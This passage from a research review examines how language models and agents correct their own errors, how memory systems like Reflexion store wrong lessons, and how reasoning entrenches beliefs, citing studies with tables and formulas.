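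Even when a model is told exactly where its mistakes are, correcting them can lower its accuracy if that accuracy is already high enough. A solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer, and redoing that step can make the answer wrong. For a puzzle about tracking swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

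A model can also fix an answer without finding the mistake. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on school mathematics problems they had got wrong. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 29% of them when asked to check and revise. It had presumably solved some problems again from scratch and happened to get them right. That is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but an agent writing a lesson needs to know what went wrong the first time.

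Li also had each model locate its own error and then gave it that location as a hint. The share of errors corrected fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. DeepSeek's rose from five to eight of its 30 errors, too few to conclude much from. PaLM 2, by contrast, had been helped by true locations. An agent that reads its own mistaken diagnosis on a retry is in a similar position to the models that were given their own guesses.

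Later models still had trouble locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find errors in incorrect solutions to math problems even when they were given a correct solution.

### The same error in someone else's text

Self-preference is one possible reason why a model would miss its own mistakes, but there is a more mechanical one. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places, either in the model's own unfinished reply or in a message from the user. The difference defines a self-correction blind spot:

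$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, and one of 41% in Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty multi-step solutions. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the models corrected the same errors when a user seemed to have made them.

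Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Common fine-tuning datasets consist of polished answers, and the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Much of the failure therefore came from a trained habit of continuing without correction, which a small amount of different training could weaken.

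However, planted errors differ from those a model makes unprompted. Tsui also collected natural errors that models had left uncorrected in their own output and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a new session, where it no longer appears as the model's own reply. That should help with errors the model is already able to recognise. But the low figures for natural errors suggest that a model would still miss most of its mistakes, perhaps because the gap in knowledge or the misreading that produced them is still in its weights.

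### Better prompts and better training

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argued that Huang and colleagues had caused some of the damage by telling the model to "find problems" with its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen a field as the place to find a snake in tall grass. When asked to find problems, it noted that snakes also live elsewhere and changed its answer to a tropical forest. Liu and colleagues reran the test with neutral wording and the models' random sampling turned off.

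| Model | First answer | After a request to find problems | After a neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

These averages over several benchmarks support the criticism. Asking the model to find problems lowered accuracy for three of the four models, much as the challenges did in the FlipFlop experiment. Neutral wording removed the loss but added only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues saw a larger gain, from 73.7% to 85.4%, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. That model initially scored lower on GSM8K than the 3-billion-parameter version, so its first answers may have failed for an easily fixed reason, such as formatting. Prompts for agents that learn from failure often resemble the biased version, because they include an instruction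 to explain what went wrong.

Training can go further than prompting. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. This mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone. Their own method, SCoRe, has the model answer each problem twice and rewards it for the result. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns an extra

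$\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The model gains by turning a wrong answer into a right one and loses by doing the opposite.

Before this training, a second attempt lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Of this 15.6-point improvement in the second attempt's effect, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. But on HumanEval, a similarly trained Gemini 1.0 Pro did learn to fix more wrong answers, raising the share of all problems it fixed from 7.9% to 15.2%.

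SCoRe needs an answer key throughout training, but not when the model is in use. It still relies on outside feedback, which training builds into the model's weights.

### Reasoning models and the present limit

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they are trained with rewards for correct answers. Tsui found that these models' blind spot was small and sometimes negative, so they do catch errors planted in their own text. But they are much less likely to change course after reaching an answer.

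*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflection after such a point confirmed the answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection after the first possible answer took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Much of this confirmation was justified, because the first answer was often right. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong conclusion, despite the reasoning that followed.

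Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked at cases where Qwen3-8B reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. They showed the model both answers without saying which was which, and it picked the later one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model picked it in 7% of cases on one benchmark and in none on another.

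More reasoning may also make a model more confident in a wrong fact. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Whether reasoning also makes a model more confident in its opinions is a separate question, because opinions can't be checked against a correct answer.

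The most favourable recent results come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on several benchmarks. When the models' results were pooled, a review raised accuracy on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check, and a review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The other benchmarks included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, which contains expert-level exam questions. The table gives some of these results in terms of the break-even formula, along with those of Kumar and colleagues.

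| Model and task | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled ($h$) | Wrong answers fixed ($f$) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6% | 30% | 10% | −11.2 |
| The same model after SCoRe | 60.0% | 2% | 15% | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |
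| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | +1.1 |

A model's accuracy can rise even when it judges its own answers poorly. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had few right answers to begin with.

When reviewing its answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, so the 2023 account of reviews making correct work worse does not apply to it. But three quarters of its wrong answers on the multiple-choice tasks were still wrong after the review, as were about 90% of those on the open-ended BBEH tasks.

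Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily someone could check an answer to each BBEH task. Review tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), and it helped little or not at all on tasks such as recommending a film. Models therefore seem to be limited now more by having nothing to check their answers against than by unwillingness to revise. A model has nothing to check against when it has a fact wrong or has misread the question. Questions of values may be harder still, although none of these experiments tested one.

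### What each kind of feedback tells the model

One way to look for more evidence is to ask the same model again and take the most common answer. Shen and Yao give a condition for when this works. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a question correctly and $\kappa$ the share of its wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong one. More votes help only if

$p - \kappa(1-p) > 0$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 80% of its errors are the same wrong answer. If the model votes by sampling many answers, the right answer gets 40% of the votes on average and the common wrong answer gets 48%, so adding samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Shen and Yao found that the errors of the models they sampled often clustered this way, and that larger models' errors clustered more.

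Answers from other models can help correct a model's mistakes. When Qwen3-4B's intermediate and final answers disagreed, Shen and Yao had three different models solve the question without seeing either answer, and counted their votes. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 59% to 66%, but it reached only 60.7% when Qwen3-4B read answers from a pool of models and chose among them. Some of the gain probably came from the outside models' greater knowledge, since one of them had 70 billion parameters. Even so, the outside answers helped more when Qwen3-4B did not judge them.

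A correct example can also help a model handle flawed reasoning. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with worked examples that contained irrelevant or false steps. Asking the model to correct itself lowered its accuracy on most of the tasks. A method that gave it one clean example to compare with the flawed ones, and took a vote over several answers, raised accuracy by 17.8% on average.

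| Feedback | What it tells the model | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A challenge that follows every answer | Nothing about whether the answer is right | Whether anything is wrong |
| Pass or fail | Whether the attempt failed | Where, why and what to do instead |
| The location of the first error | Which step to redo | Why the step was wrong |
| An error message, or a test with its expected result | How the outcome differed from the intended one | Which decision caused the difference |
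| A correct worked example | What a sound method looks like | Where its own method departed from it |
| An independent answer from another model | That other reasoning led elsewhere | Which answer is right |

Feedback that improves a model's next answer may still contain too little information for the model to write a lesson. A pass-or-fail signal lets a model keep its successes and try something else after a failure, which accounts for most of the early gains on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show why an answer failed. Partial detail may not be enough either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on code repair in which strong models failed to correct their programs when they saw test cases without the desired outcomes.

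## How wrong diagnoses become stored lessons

When an agent misdiagnoses a failure, it stores the wrong diagnosis and reads it again on later attempts. Two studies from 2026 examined both the stored notes and the scores that followed. Both found notes that repeated or defended an error, but neither establishes how much of this came from the model's weights.

### Notes that name the wrong object

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) analysed public logs from Reflexion, a method in which a model writes a note after each failure and then retries. In these logs, GPT-3.5 attempted each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld up to 15 times. It failed 50 of the tasks on the first attempt, so it wrote at least one note for each of those.

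Dixit and colleagues use the term memory confabulation for a false account of a task that an agent writes into memory and keeps acting on, even though the game displays the correct task at every attempt. In psychology, a person confabulates when they mistake something they made up for something they observed.

To find such cases, they looked for repetition. For a task with $n$ notes, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

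$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{number of notes after the first that nearly match an earlier note}}{n-1}$

Two notes nearly match if a text-comparison program gives them a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. The rate is the share of an agent's notes, after the first, that nearly match an earlier one. If an agent writes five notes and two of the last four are near copies, the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen when the rate is 0.5 or higher, which happened in 16 of the 50 tasks.

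The agent wrote 121 notes on those 16 tasks, and none of them named the object the task was about. In one task, it had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks, the notes had the right destination but the wrong object.

RRR measures only repetition, so it rises when a model repeats a correct note because the task is still too hard for it, just as it would for a false note. Tasks with higher RRR also took more attempts (a rank correlation of 0.81), but part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, since each new note has more earlier notes to match.

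### Did the notes do harm?

Dixit and colleagues' detailed results suggest that standard Reflexion solved some of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, the limit they used in their own experiments, although they report that it solved none. They list how many trials Reflexion needed to solve each task, and 12 of the 16 figures are below ten. The figures add up to 121, the same as the number of notes, as we would expect if the agent wrote one note after each failure and stopped when it succeeded.

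The original results also fit this reading. Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion left four of the 134 tasks unsolved after 12 attempts, although they named GPT-3 as the model. Four of the 16 figures are 12 or higher, matching the four unsolved tasks. Reflexion therefore probably solved 12 of these 16 tasks within ten attempts, whereas the best remedy Dixit and colleagues tried solved three.

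Dixit and colleagues also reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5, erasing its notes before every attempt. Two tasks, both about examining an object under a lamp, took one trial instead of seven and eight. The agent failed each of the other 14 ten times. They concluded that the notes had harmed the agent on the first two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for it. But if the original agent eventually solved most of those 14, they were not too hard, and its notes may have helped. A change in the model or the set-up between the two runs could also explain the difference.

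The two successes are also weak evidence. An agent has no notes on its first attempt in either condition, so erasing them cannot explain a first-attempt success. If attempts are counted from zero, as the number of notes suggests, the successes came on the second attempt. Even then, one rerun of each task is not enough to separate the effect of the notes from luck.

Reflexion helps some newer models on average, even though some of the notes it stores are misleading. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared it on ALFWorld with an agent that kept no notes. With Reflexion, success rose from 29% to 47% for Llama 4 Scout, from 70% to 87% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 73% to 98% for Gemma 4 31B.

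### Does more detailed feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues blame vague feedback, because a model that learns only that it failed may write down a guess about the cause as fact. They compared logs from four kinds of task:

| Tasks | Feedback | Cases counted as frozen |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Success or failure | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) |
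| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Success or failure | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The HotpotQA figure counts questions that the agent never answered correctly, whether or not it repeated its notes, so it does not belong in this comparison. The gap between ALFWorld and HumanEval is small enough to be due to chance. WebShop's rate is much higher, but shopping differs from programming in other ways. Shinn and colleagues stopped their own WebShop test after four attempts without improvement, and thought the agent needed more varied searches.

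In 121 of the 218 shopping notes from frozen cases, the agent's diagnosis was vague. It described a symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, without identifying which requirement for size, colour or price it had missed.

A better test of the explanation is to change the feedback and keep the tasks the same. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that searched each failed ALFWorld attempt for repeated actions and actions that returned "Nothing happens", then put these in the prompt for the next note. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. However, the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, so the rise in correct names is weak evidence for the value of the extracted failures.

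With this prompt the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no notes. The additional task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Earlier notes had misled the agent about where it was, and it kept trying to use a lamp it had not walked to. After seeing the failed action listed, it looked for another lamp and succeeded. With a simpler change, which required the model to quote the failed step before explaining it, the agent solved no more tasks than with no notes.

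More detailed feedback did not stop the repetition in programming. On one HumanEval problem, GPT-3.5 had written nine nearly identical notes about a search that failed to update its upper and lower bounds, without identifying the input that caused the failure. Dixit and colleagues gave the model the failing test and the error type for this problem and three other frozen ones. It solved two of the four, the same number as without those details.

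The reported average RRR on these problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44. But that average counts two problems as zero because the model solved them on the first attempt and wrote no notes. On the two problems where it wrote notes, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. All 18 notes mentioned the correct type of error, but the model could report an error accurately many times without finding its cause.

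GPT-4o-mini, a slightly newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its notes on the ALFWorld tasks using Reflexion's ordinary prompt, so pass-or-fail feedback does not force a model to get the object wrong. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its average RRR was 0.53. On one task, it wrote its plans as numbered lists and then typed lines from them into the game as commands, for nine attempts in a row.

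### Where did the tomato come from?

The wrong objects are evidence of the model's prior only if they came from its weights, which Dixit and colleagues did not test. The mug example does not look like an effect of training, because nothing about a mug and a coffee machine suggests a tomato. A model that relied on what usually happens in kitchens might instead change "cool the mug" to "heat the mug", since people rarely chill a mug before putting it in a coffee machine.

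The model may have copied the objects from its prompt. Reflexion's prompt for writing notes included two worked examples, each with a failed attempt and an ideal note about it, and its prompt for acting included two complete successful attempts. A weak model could mistake objects in these examples for objects in its own task. The model was also given its earlier notes, so it could repeat the first error by copying it, even without a strong prior in its weights.

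Material from other tasks is another possible source. Dixit and colleagues say the agent in the desk lamp task followed a search route based on the layout of an earlier room. They do not explain how that route could have reached the agent when Reflexion keeps each task's notes separate.

Some of the notes may have been correct. Dixit and colleagues took each task's object from the name of its game file and searched the notes for it. If the old logs numbered the tasks in a different order from the files, every note would have been compared with the wrong task. This would explain how the agent could apparently solve most of these tasks without ever naming the object. ALFWorld includes tasks about tomatoes, and Shinn and colleagues give chilling one as an example. This is a conjecture, but anyone with the logs could test it by comparing the task description in each log with the file name.

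If the labels are right, a researcher could replace the objects in the worked examples and rerun the model. Notes that changed with the examples would suggest that the model had copied from them. If the tomato still appeared after the researcher removed it from everything the model could read, the weights would be a much more likely source.

### Errors that the agent defends

The second study, *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), used more recent models, and people checked the models' lessons against the full record of each attempt. It defines a Self-Confirmation Trap as an error that an agent makes during a task and then endorses or justifies in a stored lesson. This excludes accurate records of a failure and mistakes that first appear when the model writes the lesson.

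In one invented example, an airline agent's rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for booking changes. The agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects it. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, with the forbidden payment still included. In one of the recorded runs, an agent did try to pay for a flight change with a certificate. The error concerns a company rule that the agent could read, so it is a task error and isn't evidence about the model's values.

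Zhu and colleagues compared four methods of writing lessons on retail customer-service tasks. Three people labelled the lessons without knowing which method had produced them. They decided by majority whether each lesson was a trap, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it agreed with the evidence.

| Method | How the lessons are written | Traps | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-reflection | A model draws lessons from its own single attempt | 22% | 3.5 |
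| ReasoningBank | The model first judges whether its attempt succeeded | 16% | 3.8 |
| ReasoningBank with comparison | The model compares four of its own attempts | 11% | 4.0 |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | Different models attempt, write and review | 5% | 4.5 |

These rates come only from tasks with at least one failed attempt, so they would probably be lower across all tasks. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of lessons for each method or how often the annotators agreed, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

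The fall from 16% to 11% came from giving the same model four attempts to compare, without a second model. If its weights had led it to make and defend the same error every time, comparing the attempts would not have exposed it. Some traps therefore seem to depend on what happened in one attempt. The rest could reflect a stable tendency of the model or a rule that is easy to misread, and the labels do not separate these two explanations.

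Lessons from direct self-reflection barely helped on new tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested the agent on airline, retail and telecoms tasks that they had excluded from the lesson-writing stage. It succeeded 76.5% of the time with self-reflection lessons, 76.4% with no memory, and 85.1% with lessons from Execute-Distill-Verify.

### What a stricter review costs

Execute-Distill-Verify builds the memory in three stages. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without access to each other's work. A third model then compares the four attempts with the rules and the tools' outputs, and proposes one to three lessons. Finally, the first two models vote separately on each lesson, and the software stores only those that both approve. None of the models has access to the correct answers.

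To measure the effect of the vote, people labelled a set of proposed lessons as correct or incorrect. About 80% were correct. Scaled to 1,000 proposed lessons, the results were:

| Rule for storing a lesson | Correct lessons kept (of 800) | Wrong lessons kept (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 800 | 200 |
| Reviewer A approves | 720 | 80 |
| Reviewer B approves | 704 | 64 |
| Both approve | 656 | 24 |

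The unanimous vote removes 88% of the wrong lessons, but it also loses 18% of the correct ones. Adding reviewer B to reviewer A blocks another 56 wrong lessons and discards another 64 correct ones. Whether the second reviewer is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong lesson does and how much a correct one helps.

Zhu and colleagues measured the harm on retail tasks where the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed as a trap. They ran the tasks with the lesson unchanged, removed, or corrected, and kept the other retrieved lessons the same.

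| Version of the lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each row covers 60 runs, but an unstated number of these repeat the same tasks, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Even so, the wrong lesson seems to have affected the agent's behavior. The agent made the same error in 30% of runs without the lesson, which suggests that the lesson strengthened an existing tendency, whether it came from the model or from the tasks.

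In a small test on AppWorld, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that correct instructions helped more than wrong ones hurt. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of instructions, one correct and one wrong, for 30 tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks with no instructions, 40% with the correct ones (about five more tasks) and 20% with the wrong ones (about one fewer). In a case like that, a strict review could reduce performance more by rejecting good lessons than it improves it by blocking bad ones. Zhu and colleagues were likely to find a larger harm because they chose cases in which the bad lesson was already in front of the agent and relevant to a known error.

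### More models, or a better method?

Execute-Distill-Verify uses three models, while each method it beat used only one to write lessons. The additional models may catch errors that the original model would accept, or they may just add knowledge it lacks. Zhu and colleagues ran several controls on retail tasks that the agents had already attempted while building the memory. In every control, MiniMax-M2.1 attempted the tasks, and only the method of writing lessons changed.

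| Source of the lessons | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 82.2% |
| ReasoningBank with comparison | 86.0% |
| The same, with two other models reviewing | 86.4% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify, MiniMax-M2.1 in every role | 86.6% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify, GLM-4.7 in every role | 87.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify with three models, no final vote | 87.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify with three models | 88.6% |

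The full method beat ReasoningBank with comparison by 2.6 points, but the lead shrank to 0.6 points when MiniMax-M2.1 filled every role, so most of the gain depended on the other models. Some of it may come from better knowledge, since GLM-4.7 alone wrote slightly more useful lessons than MiniMax-M2.1. Adding two outside reviewers to ReasoningBank raised its score by only 0.4 points. These differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error.

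The controls measure task success, and there is no trap rate for the single-model versions, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 11% to 5% came from using different models and how much from separating the roles. The review itself also has a weakness, because the reviewers' prompt puts the official rules and previously stored lessons in the same field. A false lesson already in memory could therefore influence the vote on the next one.

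### Lessons that prevent their own test

A false lesson can last because the agent obeys it. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always returns errors with a certain setting. The agent stops using that setting, so it never gets the successful reply that would disprove the lesson. Advice to do something is easier to correct because the agent tests it with each use.

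Suppose an approach works with probability $q$ whenever the agent tries it, and the agent tries it on a given task with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tasks is

$1-(1-\varepsilon q)^n$

Suppose an approach works 60% of the time. An agent that always tries it has a 99% chance of at least one success within five tasks. If the agent has stored "this approach never works" and tries it on only 2% of tasks, that chance falls to 6%, and it reaches only 45% after 50 tasks. An agent that follows the lesson completely will never see the approach succeed, because it never tries it.

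The prior therefore affects which evidence an agent collects, as well as how the agent interprets it. In the earlier example of the expired access key, the model inclined to blame the service avoids it, while the one inclined to blame the key sends another request and may receive a message that shows the actual cause.

Keeping score of lessons may not solve this. Wang and colleagues tested a version of AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes its lowest-scoring lessons. If a lesson was in view during $u$ tasks and the agent succeeded on $s$ of them, its score is approximately

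$\frac{s}{u}\times\ln(1+u)$

A needless ban that was in view for 20 tasks, of which the agent solved 16 by a slower route, would score 2.4. A sound lesson in view for five tasks, all successful, would score only 1.8. The ban gets credit for successes it did nothing to cause, and the score doesn't account for tasks the agent might have solved without the ban.

A wrong lesson can also produce new lessons like itself, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. The agent follows the lesson, the software saves a record of the attempt, and the model later draws a new lesson from that record. Deleting the original lesson leaves the record in place. To look for this effect, they flagged lessons associated with lower success rates. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from attempts made with a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage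 points. However, some lessons may have been flagged only because the agent retrieved them on hard tasks, in which case lessons from similar tasks would be flagged too.

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores records of attempts but no lessons. For each new task, the model either reads similar records directly or uses them to write temporary advice, which the software deletes afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that saved the advice.

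| Model and tasks | Success when advice is saved | Success when advice is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Deleting the advice helped in all four cases, and it helped the weaker model most. Wang and colleagues did not check how much of the saved advice was false, so some of the gain may have come from deleting advice that was correct but unsuited to the new task.

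Anti-Persistence also encourages the agent to try neglected options. It chooses among four ways of using past records, such as copying what worked or listing mistakes to avoid, and adds a bonus to the average result of each:

$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$

Here $N$ is the number of similar past tasks it looks at, usually ten, and $n$ is how many of them used that option. An option used once gets a bonus of 0.76, while one used seven times gets 0.29. Since a success is worth at most 1, the bonus is large enough that an option that failed on its only trial can be chosen again. But the bonus applies only to ways of using memory, so it doesn't encourage an agent that has stopped calling a service to try that service again.

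Du suggests requiring an agent to cite specific events for each lesson. This would block lessons with no basis, but an agent could still cite three failures caused by one expired key as evidence that a service is unreliable. Du also mentions letting lessons expire. If a lesson to avoid a service expired after a month, the agent would call the service again and find out whether it worked, but it would also repeat some failures that correct lessons had prevented.

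## How prior opinions steer reflection on contested and moral questions

An agent can check a lesson about whether a service works by trying the service again. But suppose the agent withheld news of a delivery delay from a customer who already seemed upset, and must write a lesson about that decision. The log records what the agent did and how the customer replied, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should have been more open. There is no unit test for values, so researchers cannot count how often reflections on them are wrong. They can measure how reflection changes a model's opinion and compare what differently trained models conclude from the same material.

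### Why a change of mind should be unpredictable

A person who expects tomorrow's news to make them more confident in a claim already has a reason to be more confident today. For a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the changes it expects must therefore cancel out. If $b$ is its present belief, written as a probability, and $\Delta b$ is the next change in that belief, then for every value $p$

$E[\Delta b \mid b = p] = 0$

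If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the belief it expects to hold after seeing new evidence equals, on average, its current belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Suppose the agent with the expired access key gives 80% to "this service is unreliable" and is about to send three requests. By its own estimates, there is a 66% chance of three unexplained failures, which would lower its belief to 73%, and a 34% chance of some other outcome, which would raise its belief to 94% on average. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 80%, the same as its current belief.

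He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to move a belief further in the direction it already leaned. They recorded a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line to the changes. The Martingale Score is the slope of that line:

$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \overline{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \overline{b})^2}$

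In an invented example, a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions, and reasoning moves them by −0.03, 0 and +0.03. The top of the fraction is 0.018 and the bottom is 0.18, so the score is 0.1. The two outer beliefs are now 10% further from 0.5. If every step of reasoning had that score, a belief of 0.6 would reach about 0.66 after five steps without any new evidence.

A model that never changed its mind would score 0. The score therefore detects reasoning that strengthens an opinion, and it misses plain stubbornness.

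### Scores on forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks. The models forecast events listed on prediction sites, assessed opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people post a strong view and invite counterarguments), and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a conference should accept it. The models reasoned step by step in the chain-of-thought condition and argued against copies of themselves in the debate condition.

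With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had positive scores. The reported averages per reasoning step were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. Every model scored higher on ChangeMyView than on forecasting under every prompt.

The paper-review average seems to have been calculated from absolute values. All three negative scores came from that domain, and keeping their signs lowers the average to 0.057. They also all came from a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. He and colleagues do not explain this.

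Another prompt told models to consider that they might be wrong. Averaging the published chain-of-thought scores over the six models shows where it helped:

| Domain | No added prompt | "You may be wrong" | "Argue only for your belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The critical-thinking prompt reduced entrenchment on forecasts, but it hardly changed the scores in the two domains that depend on judgement. The reported overall average fell only from 0.075 to 0.072. Adding "be self-critical" to an agent's reflection prompt may therefore help least on contested questions.

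Debate lowered entrenchment in He and colleagues' pooled analysis, but the effect varied by domain. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 scores under debate were negative, though none differed reliably from zero. In paper review, scores averaged 0.143 under debate, higher than under chain of thought. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed the least entrenchment overall. Current models get far more of this training, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

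### Other explanations for a positive score

A reasoner can respond correctly to evidence and still get a positive score. The martingale property holds for the changes in belief that a reasoner itself expects, and these match the actual changes only if its starting beliefs are well calibrated. If a forecaster says 60% for events that happen 90% of the time, good evidence will usually push that forecast up, so the score will be positive.

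He and colleagues' forecasting results are some evidence against this explanation. They compared the Martingale Score with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Set-ups with Martingale Scores near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, while those with Martingale Scores near 0.04 had slightly worse ones. If the models' initial forecasts had merely been underconfident, moving further in the same direction should have improved them. The team did not establish the same link for paper review, and ChangeMyView has no outcomes to compare with.

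A larger concern is that GPT-4o supplied the probabilities used to measure belief, instead of the models stating their own. It read each chain of reasoning as an outside observer and gave its own belief before the first step and at every step. The results may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to an argument. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of three other judge models (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78) and of two people who rated about 20 questions each (0.88 and 0.72).

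GPT-4o could also see the whole argument when it filled in the first belief. Although He and colleagues told it to use only the steps up to each point, the conclusion may still have influenced its earlier entries. That alone could make the score positive. If an argument ended in favour of a claim, the first entry would be too high and the recorded change would still be upwards, with the reverse for an argument that ended against the claim. A safer design would have the judge rate each step before it sees the next one.

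None of the models in these experiments wrote or read stored lessons. If the results also apply to agents that do, an agent that reasons at length about a contested decision and then writes a note would record a more confident opinion than it started with, and the note would not show that the added confidence came from reasoning alone.

### Testing a belief by looking for agreement

Even an agent that keeps testing a belief may choose only tests that are likely to confirm it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Failing to Falsify*, using a game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to discover it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 gets a "yes" and learns little. Trying 1-2-3 would also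 get a "yes", which would show that the guess was wrong.

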